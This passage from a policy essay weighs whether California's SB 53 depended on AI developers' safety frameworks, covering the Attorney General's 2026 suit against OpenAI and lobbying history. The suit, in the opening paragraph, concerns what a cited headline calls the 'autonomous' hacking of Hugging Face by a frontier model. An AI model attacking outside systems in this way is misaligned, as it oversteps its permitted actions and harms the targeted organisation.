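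On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, seeking civil penalties and changes to the company's business practices. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026) accuses OpenAI of both misleading and endangering the public. *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Holtzclaw, 2026) reports that the suit alleges a violation of the Unfair Competition Law, a decades-old general statute against unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. The first big case about a frontier model's behavior therefore relies at least partly on a law that neither the nonprofits nor the developers wrote.

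OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the capture argument, in which the company already had the law it wanted. But OpenAI had other reasons to ask, since a stricter law was likely after the attack and would also bind its competitors. The Carnegie guide also calls for the state to get better information on serious incidents and for stronger outside evaluation of developers' claims. It describes SB 53 as a first step meant to produce evidence for later policies. By that standard, the attack exposed a failure, because the law did not require anyone to give the state evidence about the attack.

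### Would these laws exist without the frameworks, or without the outsiders?

Outsiders could have written most of SB 53 without drawing on developers' policies. Incident reports, whistleblower rules, the computing threshold and CalCompute all had precedents outside those policies. Older industries, such as nuclear power and aviation, also have a duty to write safety plans. European officials went further than California in specifying what a framework must contain. According to Zhang and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice asks developers to define tiers of risk, including at least one for abilities that no current model has, and to estimate when their models might reach that tier.

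Without the promises that companies made in Seoul, outsiders would have lacked proof that such plans were practical for AI. Lofgren and Eshoo had objected that the science was not ready, and the bill's academic supporters answered by pointing to those promises. A framework requirement would otherwise have looked like an experiment on the state's most valuable industry. The sponsors might then have put more weight on licensing or liability, which had much less chance of getting past Newsom. They would still have had a workable rule to propose, but Newsom probably would not have signed it in 2025.

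It is even less likely that the frameworks would have become law by then without outsiders. Anthropic first proposed a legal duty to publish a framework in its July 2024 letter on SB 1047, to replace stricter rules that Wiener and the sponsors had already written. OpenAI and Google spent part of 2025 asking the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. Perhaps some law would have followed the Hugging Face attack anyway, because OpenAI then asked for tougher rules. But that law would have come at least a year after SB 53, and legislators would have written it during an emergency, when no company was legally required to follow a published framework.
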